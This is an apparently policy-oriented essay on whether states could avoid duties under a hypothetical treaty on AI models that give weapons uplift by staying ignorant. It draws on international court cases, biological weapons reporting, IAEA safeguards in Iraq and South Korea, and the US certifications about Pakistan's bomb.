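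The judges did not infer Albania's knowledge merely from its control of its own waters. Control alone does not prove that a state knew, or ought to have known, what happened in its waters, and it does not shift the burden of proof. But a state asked for an explanation cannot just plead ignorance, and it may have to say how it used its means of finding out. Because a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another country, the judges allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no reasonable doubt.

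Albania had watched the strait so closely that its forces fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts went to the coast and sent out a small, blacked-out ship on a moonless night. Observers at a lookout point heard it at 1,800 metres and first saw it at 570 metres.

Albania's behaviour after the explosions also counted against it. Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry, while Albania held no investigation. Once Albania knew about the minefield, it protested about British ships in its waters but not about the mines.

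A tribunal judging a government over an AI model could run its own version of the night exercise. Its experts could test the model as released, using only the elicitation methods known at the time, to see whether ordinary testing would have found the uplift.

That would show what testers would have seen, but not whether the government had any testers. The experts in the Corfu Channel case concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelayers, and Albania itself had said it kept lookout posts in the area. Without those posts, the case against it would have been much weaker. A government that had never hired a tester could quite plausibly claim that it had noticed nothing, which would be hard for a government with its own testers inside a leading AI company.

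### What Serbia should have known

*Bosnia v. Serbia* offers a way to hold the less watchful government responsible. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had long given those forces money and military support. The International Court of Justice (2007) considered separately whether Serbia had been complicit in the genocide and whether it had failed to prevent it.

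Complicity required knowledge. The Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the killings shortly before they began, and Bosnia could not conclusively show that anyone had told Belgrade. Serbia was therefore not complicit. (The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) uses the looser phrase "was aware or should have been aware", but the judgment itself requires an accomplice to have acted knowingly.)

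A state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. Belgrade's leaders knew how deep the hatred around Srebrenica was, and on 14 July a European Union negotiator pressed President Slobodan Milošević to get aid workers access to the area. Serbia could not show that it had done anything to stop the killings. It had therefore breached its duty to prevent them, although nobody had proved that it knew a genocide was under way.

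The judges required a state to show *due diligence*, which here meant using all the means reasonably available to it. The state does not have to succeed, but it cannot defend itself by arguing that those means would have failed. How much it must do depends partly on its influence over the people who may commit the crime. A government usually has far more influence over an AI company on its own territory than Belgrade had over an army across the border. For example, it can delay a model's release.

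However, the judges said they were interpreting only the Genocide Convention, not making a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. They also held that a state breaches such a duty only if the event happens, so a government that ignored a serious risk would not be in breach if the event never occurred.

For AI, whether and when a state breached a treaty would therefore depend largely on which event the treaty required it to prevent. If that event was an attack, a government could leave a dangerous model on the market for years without a breach, as long as nobody used it successfully. The hypothetical treaty requires states to prevent the release of dangerous models, so the breach would occur on the day of release.

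### What if one agency knows and another does not?

If an intelligence service hid a finding of weapons uplift from the ministry that reports under the treaty, the ministry's honest ignorance would probably not protect the state. Moynihan writes that a state has the relevant knowledge if any person or group whose acts are legally attributable to the state has it. A junior intelligence officer's knowledge could be enough.

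A similar division of knowledge did little to protect Serbia. After the genocide, it had a duty to help arrest General Ratko Mladić, whom an international tribunal had charged as one of those most responsible. According to press reports, Serbia's foreign minister said that the intelligence services knew where Mladić was living but had not told the authorities who could order his arrest, because some officers were still loyal to him. The International Court of Justice gave weight to this and other evidence and found that Serbia had failed to cooperate. It did not set a general rule about what counts as a state's knowledge.

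It is harder to attribute knowledge to a government when no single person has all the relevant facts. Suppose one government chemist learns that a model answers a dangerous question in detail, and another learns that this answer would solve a problem most amateurs cannot solve. If they never speak, neither knows that the model gives uplift. American prosecutors sometimes use a "collective knowledge" doctrine, which adds together what a company's employees know, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (2012). Moynihan's rule does not clearly allow this. A government could exploit that uncertainty by dividing a test among several offices and asking nobody to combine the results.

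The gap is bigger for company employees, who do not ordinarily act on the state's behalf. If they find uplift and tell no official, the state does not have that knowledge. A government that leaves all testing to companies and asks only for a signed certificate can keep the damaging details out of its own files. Its position is weaker if it has formally given a company the state's authority to test, because the company's conduct in that role could then count as the state's.

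### Which treaty wording rewards ignorance?

Existing weapons treaties differ in how much a state can gain by not looking.

| Clause | Key words | Does it mention knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6(3) | A state must not authorise certain arms transfers if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" of how the recipient would use them | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | A state must never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits | No |
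| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | A state must not transfer weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", or assist any state, group of states or international organisation to get them | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | A state must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making of such weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control | No |

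The Arms Trade Treaty's clause gives states the most direct incentive to stay ignorant. It bars a state from authorizing an arms transfer if it knows the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, so an official who has never asked what the buyer's army does can honestly say that the state doesn't know. Switzerland tried to narrow this gap when it ratified the treaty, by declaring that reliable information giving substantial grounds to believe the arms would be used this way is enough to bar a transfer.

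Article 7 of the same treaty also limits the reward for not knowing. If Article 6 does not already prohibit an export, the exporting state must assess the risk of serious violations before authorising it. But an honest assessment may produce the knowledge that stops the sale, and a superficial one probably won't. An exporter that wants the sale therefore has a reason to assess the risk superficially, which is the arms-trade equivalent of thin testing.

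Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to assist "anyone", including terrorists, in activity the convention prohibits. The article does not mention knowledge, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but a government lawyer could still argue that nobody can "assist" a plot without being aware of it. Article I binds the state itself. A company's chatbot is covered through Article VII, which requires states to forbid people on their territory to do what the convention prohibits.

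Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans assistance only to states, groups of states and international organisations. It bans transfers to any recipient, but only of biological agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. Advice from a chatbot to a lone extremist therefore does not clearly fall under either ban, regardless of what the state knew.

Ignorance is least useful to a state under Article IV, which imposes a duty to prevent. Judges who followed *Bosnia v. Serbia* would ask what the state should have learned. But the article covers weapons made in places the state controls, so it might not apply to a model that helped someone abroad. It also lets each government initially decide which measures are "necessary", and the parties' patchy reports make those decisions hard to check.

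The hypothetical treaty mixes these approaches. Its duties not to release dangerous models, and to stop companies from releasing them, have no knowledge requirement. But the duties to restrict a model and notify the other parties begin only when a test finds uplift, which gives states even more reason to stay ignorant than the Arms Trade Treaty does. A government might be almost certain from intelligence reports that a model gave uplift, but those duties would not require it to restrict the model until a test confirmed this. Drafters could instead make the duties begin when the state should have known that the model gave uplift.

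### A cancelled test

Imagine scientists at a national laboratory write to tell their minister that, in a small pilot study, a company's new open model helped beginners complete steps they usually fail. They put the chance of serious uplift at 80 per cent and propose a six-week trial. The minister's office cancels the trial and asks them to put nothing more in writing. The company releases the model, and a year later a foreign university shows that the model gives real help with a pathogen.

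Under the *Global-Tech* test, this government would probably be willfully blind. Its own scientists thought uplift highly probable, and cancelling the trial was a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. The minister could reply that he disagreed with them, since a person who really believes something is false isn't willfully blind to it. He would be more convincing with a second expert opinion from the time. If he had stopped the trial because the laboratory was insecure, he would probably have moved it elsewhere or asked the company to wait.

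The case is simpler under a duty to prevent. The government's scientists had told it about a serious risk and it did nothing, so nobody would have to decide whether its avoidance amounted to knowledge.

The threat of such a ruling would not necessarily make the government report honestly. Suppose the warning raises the chance of uplift in the worked example from 30 to 80 per cent, and outside discovery reduces the government's payoff by 150, or by 250 if its knowledge is proven. Cancelling the test then gives a payoff of −24, slightly better than −26 for a thorough secret test. If a tribunal treated the cancellation as knowledge, the payoff from cancelling would fall to −40, and the secret test would become the better choice. A thorough test with an honest report would still have the lowest payoff, at −62.

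Concealment would at least let the government quietly ask for safeguards before the release. Worse, the doctrine could give a minister a reason to stop funding pilot studies if he expects a tribunal to use scientists' warnings against him.

### A government that never had testers

A rich country might host a leading AI company but never have employed anyone to test models. No scientist would have warned its government about this model, because none working for the government would have tested it. Officials would be honestly surprised when the foreign university published its result.

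This government would not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, because nobody in it believed that uplift was highly probable. It would probably also avoid liability under a treaty clause that required knowledge. The Corfu judges' reasoning would give little support for finding that the government knew, since it had nobody watching for uplift. If cabinet papers revealed that ministers had rejected a testing institute because it could embarrass the industry, that would show deliberate avoidance. Sarch's account could explain why the ministers deserve serious blame for this, but the papers would still not prove that they believed anything about a particular model.

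A duty to prevent would give the other parties a much better case. They could argue that a state should normally have learned of a serious risk if one of its companies was building some of the world's most capable models, other governments were testing such models, and the state could easily afford to test them too. A poor country could answer that it had no reasonable means of finding out. What a state should have learned would depend on its resources and on the state of testing at the time, so a good excuse could become a weak one within a few years.

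If a legal rule requires knowledge, a government that hired scientists and then silenced them faces more legal risk than one that never hired any. The first government behaved worse on this occasion, but unlike the second, it gave itself a chance to discover the danger.

### Would any court hear the case?

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented in some form. Britain and Albania signed a special agreement to submit their questions to the court. Bosnia relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, according to the court's overview of the case, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*.

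The weapons treaties have no equivalent. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty allow states to go to court only if both sides agree. A state can also accept the court's jurisdiction in general, but of those five only Britain has, with exceptions. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it. In practice, nobody could bring the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, before the court under these treaties without that state's consent.

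If a future treaty gave the court jurisdiction, judges could declare that a state had broken its duty, order it to stop and award compensation. The court might still be unable to obtain secret test results. In the Corfu case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders because they were secret, and the court did not hold the refusal against Britain.

Judgments also come slowly. Bosnia began its case in March 1993 and received the final judgment almost fourteen years later. It received no money, because the judges could not conclude that Serbia would have prevented the massacre by doing its duty. Albania refused for more than forty years to pay Britain the damages it owed.

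The court can act faster by issuing interim orders, which are binding. In April 1993, less than three weeks after Bosnia applied, it ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, but Yugoslavia did not obey. Still, an interim order delaying release is the court's only remedy that could come in time to restrict an open model.

Without a court, the other parties would have to judge the state themselves. They could follow the Corfu judges' approach by asking the state what it had done to find out about the model, and drawing their own conclusions if it could not say.

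## How thin have states' reports on their own weapons-related work been?

Without a court, the other parties to a weapons-assistance ban would depend heavily on what each government told them about its own companies' models. Governments have reported on their own biological and nuclear work for decades under older treaties. Some left out whole weapons programmes, some gave narrow answers to narrow questions, and some may not have known what their own laboratories were doing. All of these failures can look like deliberate ignorance from outside, but they need different remedies. A treaty has to catch governments that lie about secret laboratories and give governments that never question their laboratories a reason to do so.

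### Reports that nobody has to check

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed instead to send each other annual reports, called confidence-building measures. The first forms covered laboratories that handle dangerous organisms for permitted purposes, unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the tiny UN office that serves the convention.

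The form covered only laboratories doing "permitted" work so, read literally, it left out any laboratory that did nothing but develop weapons. In 1991 members added forms on biodefence research, past weapons programmes, national laws and vaccine factories. They have made only minor changes since.

| Year | States that reported |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2010 | 71 |
| 2016 | 83 |
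| 2021 | 92 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025 (by 12 September) | 108 |

The total first reached 100 in November 2023, according to BWPP (2023), a civil-society project that follows the convention. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) gave the 2025 figure in a background paper and expected the final count to beat the record of 113. The convention has 189 members, so about four in ten still send nothing in a typical year.

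A state risks little by filing a careless report. The support unit has no mandate to analyse the reports, and members had closed about 65 per cent of the 2025 reports to the public. Other governments can read them all but rarely do. The unit polled national officials at a workshop in late 2024, and about 60 answered. Of these, 59 per cent never or hardly ever looked at other states' reports and 7 per cent looked regularly, according to a briefing by the unit's chief recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list the lack of analysis among the system's main weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

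Some governments send thin reports because they cannot easily gather the information. The unit's chief said that in many countries the official who fills in the forms has no legal power to demand information from laboratories or other ministries. Most of the states that had never reported by 2021 were small or poor, and many probably have little to hide. A rich state has a weaker excuse, because it could pass a law giving its official that power.

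CBW Events (2025), a news service on the convention's meetings, points out that preparing a report can help a government carry out the convention at home. This can happen even if nobody checks the report, because someone has to collect the answers, but it depends on the government wanting those answers to be true.

### Perfect attendance, false reports

Only nine states reported every year from 1987 to 2021. The Soviet Union, succeeded by Russia, was one of them.

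The Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history when it sent its first reports. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge any of this work in its reports. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The American and British governments then pressed Moscow about it in private.

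The Soviet Union concealed its biological weapons program, which makes it a poor example of strategic ignorance. Soviet leaders ordered the work, paid for it and built a civilian front to disguise it. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed infected meat and kept to that story for over a decade.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme early in 1992. In its report that year, Russia used the new form on past programmes to declare offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. The form probably deserves little credit for the admission, since the Soviet Union had collapsed, defectors had talked, and Yeltsin could blame his predecessors. But it included a direct question about past work, so a false answer would have been a lie, whereas the 1987 forms had allowed states to say nothing about it.

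The confession was also incomplete. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's reports do not show what became of the programme's weapons and equipment. Since 2021 it has judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In August 2025 a Russian delegate told the other members that Russia had reported every year since 1987 and volunteered more information than the forms require. For the early years, at least, that record shows that the Soviet Union submitted its forms on time, but not that they were accurate.

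### Three American projects

The United States also reported every year. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret projects that the US reports had omitted. The CIA had copied a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs and tested it without live agents. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made only harmless relatives of anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine.

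American officials said all three projects were defensive, and the convention allows defensive research. Critics replied that the convention also bans weapons designed to spread germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for a bomblet built for study. The critics have a reasonable case about the bomblet and a weaker one about the factory.

Whoever is right about that, the reports were misleading. One of the 1991 forms covers national biodefence research, and the United States left out research that its own agencies were doing and therefore knew about. That is concealment too, although a state can conceal lawful work. The government had an honest reason for secrecy, since details of the bomblet could have helped an enemy, but it could still have reported that the projects existed without describing them.

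There was probably some real ignorance as well. Former Clinton administration officials told the newspaper that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work. An official could have filled in the American forms in good faith while three agencies kept their projects to themselves. Unclear wording on the form may also have contributed, since in 2018 members were still discussing a proposal to clarify that it covers civilian as well as military biodefence.

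Six weeks before the revelations, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added compulsory declarations and inspections to the convention. According to the newspaper, a significant reason was the wish to keep such projects secret. A voluntary report let the United States appear open while deciding what to leave out, and inspectors would have taken away that control.

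### Will the forms improve?

The collapse of that draft stopped work on verification for two decades. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with reporting and verification among its seven subjects.

Progress has been slow. The December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States*, 2025). The chair then opened and closed the convention's annual meeting on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). Another session in February 2026 made modest progress.

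Delegates made more progress in August. By the end of the session, they had agreed the whole section on annual reports and nearly all of the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The verification text is more modest than it sounds, because the last parts to be settled concern only what future discussions might cover. Every agreed paragraph also remains provisional until members accept the whole document by consensus, which means any of the 189 can block it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December.

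Russia wants the form to cover military medical research that states carry out in other countries, and complains that states doing such work currently report nothing about it. The proposal is obviously aimed at the United States. Lewis described China's arms-control proposals as targeting rivals in the same way. Negotiators on an AI treaty should expect each government to propose detailed questions about the kinds of model its rivals make.

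### Iraq and the buildings next door

Before 1991, inspectors under nuclear treaties mostly checked what states showed them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then count it and compare it with the state's accounts.

Iraq had accepted these inspections in 1972. IAEA staff regularly checked the reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and in November 1990 they found all of it in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for bombs. It had employed thousands of people at several sites, including buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had never had reason to enter. Iraq resisted the new inspections throughout, and in June 1991 its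 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of lorries carrying away enrichment equipment.

Iraq, like the Soviet Union, hid what it knew. If anyone avoided knowledge, it was the governments that had designed the inspections. During negotiations over the standard agreement in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries, pressed for inspections that would intrude as little as possible. The agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and let the IAEA request special inspections outside declared sites. But before 1991 the agency had never used that power to search for a hidden site, so a state could get a clean report by keeping accurate accounts at the sites it had declared.

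A government could exploit an AI treaty in the same way if inspectors examined only the models it had listed. A company would give inspectors its carefully tested public chatbot and keep a more capable version for its own staff.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy, the model Additional Protocol, which states may choose to accept. A state that has done so must declare much more than nuclear material:

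- research on making, enriching and reprocessing nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- every building on a nuclear site, with a description of its use;
- factories that make key equipment, such as parts for enrichment machines;
- uranium mines;
- plans for the next ten years of nuclear development.

Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium.

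One clause covers enrichment research that a private company might do without government funding or authorisation. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to find out about such work and report it. It can't plead ignorance unless it can show that it asked. The first declaration is due within 180 days, so officials have to question the country's laboratories before then.

### What South Korea found in its own laboratories

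South Korea's Protocol took effect on 19 February 2004. When the government submitted its first declaration on 23 August, it told the IAEA it had discovered in June that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory, had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts had assumed that South Korea kept strictly to the rules, because a country with so many nuclear power stations gained a great deal from a clean record.

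The scientists had used lasers to separate uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier kind that makes up most natural uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and bomb-makers usually want around 90 per cent. The experiments produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10.2 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. IAEA inspectors arrived a week after the declaration, and by November they had a longer list, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) sets out.

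| Unreported work | When | Quantity | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment by a chemical process | 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium oxide, barely enriched | It asked about published information |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel used | Inspectors' samples contained traces |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | 154 kg | South Korea disclosed it after inspectors arrived, and their checks revealed parts of it |
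| Enrichment by laser | 2000 | 200 mg | South Korea declared it |

These amounts were tiny. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, more than 11,000 times what the Korean fuel contained.

South Korea is the best case for the view that a duty to declare makes a state examine its own work. Its government had been required to report this work since 1975 and had not done so. Six months after the Protocol took effect, it reported the laser experiments. But that declaration revealed only one of the four activities, as the last column of the table shows. The others came out mainly because inspectors had samples or questions of their own.

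The government said it had known nothing. Its delegate, Cho Chang-bom, told reporters that a small group of scientists had acted for research purposes and without authorisation, VOA reported. The president of KAERI had approved the laser experiments and 14 of its scientists took part, so no minister may have heard of them. The sums were small, and the scientists had made the work part of a larger project on other metals.

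Other facts make the claim harder to believe. The IAEA asked to visit the laser laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004, after the Protocol took effect, it let inspectors in but did not let them take samples until it had filed its declaration. Throughout, it insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The order of events suggests that the government expected the samples to expose something and wanted to disclose it first.

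South Korea gave the IAEA a false report about its 1982 plutonium experiment. In September 1983 it said it had thrown away a small fuel assembly that had never been inside a working reactor. In fact the assembly had spent 82 days in one, and scientists had then dissolved it to study how to separate its plutonium. Inspectors found traces of the experiment in November 1997 and raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment until 31 March 2004.

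Somebody at the laboratory therefore concealed the plutonium work. It is less clear what ministers did. They may have questioned the scientists after 1999 and been told the truth, in which case they joined in the concealment for more than four years. They may have asked and been lied to. Or they may have deliberately avoided asking, which would be strategic ignorance. The difference matters less in law under Moynihan's rule on state knowledge, because what the president of a state laboratory knows probably counts as the state's knowledge.

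### A mild response

The IAEA's 35-state board of governors considered the report on 26 November 2004. The board called South Korea's failure to report a matter of serious concern (IAEA, 2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, welcomed South Korea's cooperation, and asked the agency's head to report again as appropriate.

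The IAEA's board did not use the word "non-compliance", which would have required it, under the agency's statute, to report the case to the UN Security Council. American presidents faced a similar choice in the 1980s when they certified to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb.

Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compares the outcome with the treatment of Iran, whose nuclear work was the subject of another IAEA report that month. It argues that South Korea had broken the same rules and had enriched uranium to a higher level than Iran had by then. The comparison is fair on the rules, but the article overstates the Korean case. It counts at least ten secret enrichment experiments from 1993, whereas the IAEA's report describes at least ten experiments connected with the laser programme. Most of these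 only evaporated uranium or studied how it absorbs light, and only those in 2000 enriched any. Iran was also building a large enrichment plant, while South Korea had dismantled its equipment.

Leniency towards states that confess can be sensible. In the worked example, a government that already knows about a breach loses 100 if it reports it, and 250 if it keeps quiet and outsiders expose the breach and prove that it knew. Reporting is therefore better only if the government puts the chance of exposure above 40 per cent. If a mild board reduces the loss from reporting to 20, that threshold falls to 8 per cent. A government that expects mild treatment also has less to fear from questioning its scientists.

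The board was just as lenient about the refused visits and the denials, however, which is harder to defend. Other governments could conclude that they can deny everything until inspectors are about to take samples, then confess and still receive lenient treatment. A better rule would reserve leniency for states that report before anyone asks.

### States with too little to report

Small quantities protocols excused some states from most of the reporting. The IAEA introduced them in the 1970s for countries with almost no nuclear material. A state qualified if it had, for example, less than 10 tonnes of natural uranium and no more than a kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with none of it in a nuclear facility such as a reactor. It then did not have to send the IAEA a first inventory or accept routine inspections, which saved work for both sides when a country had only a few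 hospital sources and no reactor.

Without an inventory or inspections, the IAEA had to take the state's word that it was below the limits. The state had little reason to find out, since a careful national count could only lose it the exemption. A state could also build an entire reactor under the original protocol, because it had to supply the design only six months before nuclear material was due to arrive.

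The IAEA's board tightened the terms in September 2005. States with an existing or planned nuclear facility no longer qualified. The others had to provide an inventory, accept inspections, and tell the IAEA as soon as they decided to build a facility. But the board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so it had to ask each of them to switch.

The IAEA's board approved Saudi Arabia's protocol, with the old wording, in June 2005, three months before the revision. The kingdom later began to build a small research reactor in Riyadh and planned nuclear power stations. In 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did. The kingdom still had the exemption then, though it was designed for states with almost nothing to inspect, and the Washington Institute noted that this left outsiders with little oversight of Saudi nuclear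 work. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called such protocols a "weakness" and urged the dozens of states that still had them to amend or give them up, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*.

The Saudi government announced in 2023 that it would give up its protocol and formally asked to do so in July 2024, VOA (2024) reported. The exemption ended on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes the decision to Saudi plans for nuclear energy. The kingdom would soon have lost the exemption anyway, once it fuelled the reactor.

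Saudi Arabia reported as little as its agreement allowed, for as long as it could. None of this is evidence that it concealed anything or avoided finding something out. The fault lay in the exemption, which lasted until the fuel had almost arrived.

Drafters of a weapons-assistance ban will probably want a similar exemption, because it would be absurd to make a country with no serious AI company run laboratory trials. But a company can train a powerful model in months, and nobody can recall an openly released one. If the exemption lasted until a state had a dangerous model, it would end too late, and only a state that had tested the model would know it had ended. A better rule, patterned on the 2005 revision, would end the exemption when a company in the country decided to build a large model or the data centre to train it.

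## Have governments avoided findings that would have obliged them to act?

Few of the states that sent thin reports faced an automatic penalty for telling the truth. But some laws, like the hypothetical treaty, require a government to do something burdensome as soon as an official formally finds that a certain fact is true. The government usually employs that official. American policy towards Pakistan in the 1980s is the best-documented example of how a government can use its control over the official who makes the finding.

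### Did Pakistan possess a bomb?

During the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan military and economic aid, and Pakistan passed American help to Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet army. Pakistan was also enriching uranium at a plant in Kahuta. President Carter had cut off aid over the plant in 1979, as a 1976 law required, but Congress gave Pakistan a waiver after Ronald Reagan took office.

Reagan's officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront the country's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about the activities of Pakistani agents, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. He later reported that Zia either did not know what was going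 on or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes*.

In 1984 a US Senate committee considered stopping aid to Pakistan unless the president certified that the country had no nuclear bomb, was not developing one and was not buying goods for one. Reagan could hardly have certified all of that, and the committee switched to a milder text, which became law in 1985 as the Pressler amendment. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one.

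This was a rule-out trigger, because the aid stopped unless the president certified that there was no bomb. He could not continue it by saying nothing, but he could interpret the word "possess" narrowly. A country could enrich uranium to weapons grade, make the other parts of a bomb and keep them in separate buildings, and a president could still argue that it possessed no device.

Reagan certified every year from 1985 to 1988. The fullest public record is for 1987, in the declassified papers of the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). In July that year, American customs officers caught Arshed Pervez trying to buy a special steel for Pakistan's enrichment machines. In August, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 per cent, although Zia had accepted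 a limit of 5 per cent in talks with Reagan. Zia laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, asked Reagan in November to keep up the pressure on Pakistan by delaying the certification. On 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan told Congress he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device".

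The conviction mattered under another law, the Solarz amendment, which ended aid to countries that illegally sought American goods for a nuclear bomb. State Department lawyers wanted the president to be free to wait until the criminal case was over. The amendment's author, Congressman Stephen Solarz, replied that Congress had meant the president to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the amendment applied and waived it on security grounds. Another congressman, James Leach, had predicted this, saying the law put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was almost inevitable.

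The State Department may also have obstructed the investigation. Armacost told Zia that the department had tried without success to learn about the customs case, and had alerted Pakistan to an urgent issue. Pervez's main contact escaped arrest by leaving the United States at the last minute. Some journalists allege a tip-off, but the papers released by 2013 do not settle the matter. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that an arms control official had similar suspicions about an earlier smuggling trial.

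Reagan's officials had the damaging information and argued about it for years, so this was not strategic ignorance in the strict sense. Reagan's certifications may even have been literally true. Adelman, one of the sharpest critics inside the government, asked for a delay to put pressure on Pakistan, and that request was consistent with believing that Pakistan had no finished bomb. Reagan avoided acting by answering a narrow question. Under an AI treaty, a government could similarly know that a model helps with most of the steps towards a weapon and still certify that the help is not "material".

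### Why the certifications stopped

President George H. W. Bush certified once more in October 1989 but did not do so in October 1990, and the aid ended. American intelligence agencies had by then concluded that Pakistan had shaped uranium metal into cores for bombs. But the Soviet army had also left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States needed Pakistan less.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Bush certified Pakistan in 1989, eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, which suggests that the withdrawal alone was not enough to end certification. But Reagan had kept certifying despite strong evidence of weapons-grade enrichment, and a president who still needed Pakistan might have found a way to certify again.

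The cut-off did not stop the programme. The United States held back F-16 fighter jets that Pakistan had already paid for, and Pakistan waited years for compensation. In 1995, as Congress debated loosening the restrictions, a senator recalled that the foreign relations committee had wanted to use aid to keep Pakistan from going nuclear, not to condone it if it did (Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in another war in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions within two weeks.

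The Pressler amendment required the president to sign a certification every year, but American law on coups sets no date by which anyone must decide whether one has happened. The law stops most aid to a country whose army overthrows an elected government. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, about $1.3 billion a year in military aid was at stake. The Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to determine whether there had been a coup, and that doing so would not serve the national interest. The army's actions were public, so officials were avoiding a legal label rather than a fact. They withheld some of the aid that October, but as a policy choice that they could reverse.

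### A flash over the South Atlantic

The US government knew much less about a flash of light that one of its satellites recorded on 22 September 1979. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and the United States used its Vela satellites to watch for them. A nuclear explosion produces a short, intense flash and then a longer one, because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela 6911 recorded such a double flash from somewhere in an area 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa.

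Vela satellites had seen 41 such flashes before, and other data had confirmed a nuclear explosion each time, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). But this time the satellite was more than two years past its design lifetime, and its two light sensors disagreed in an unusual way.

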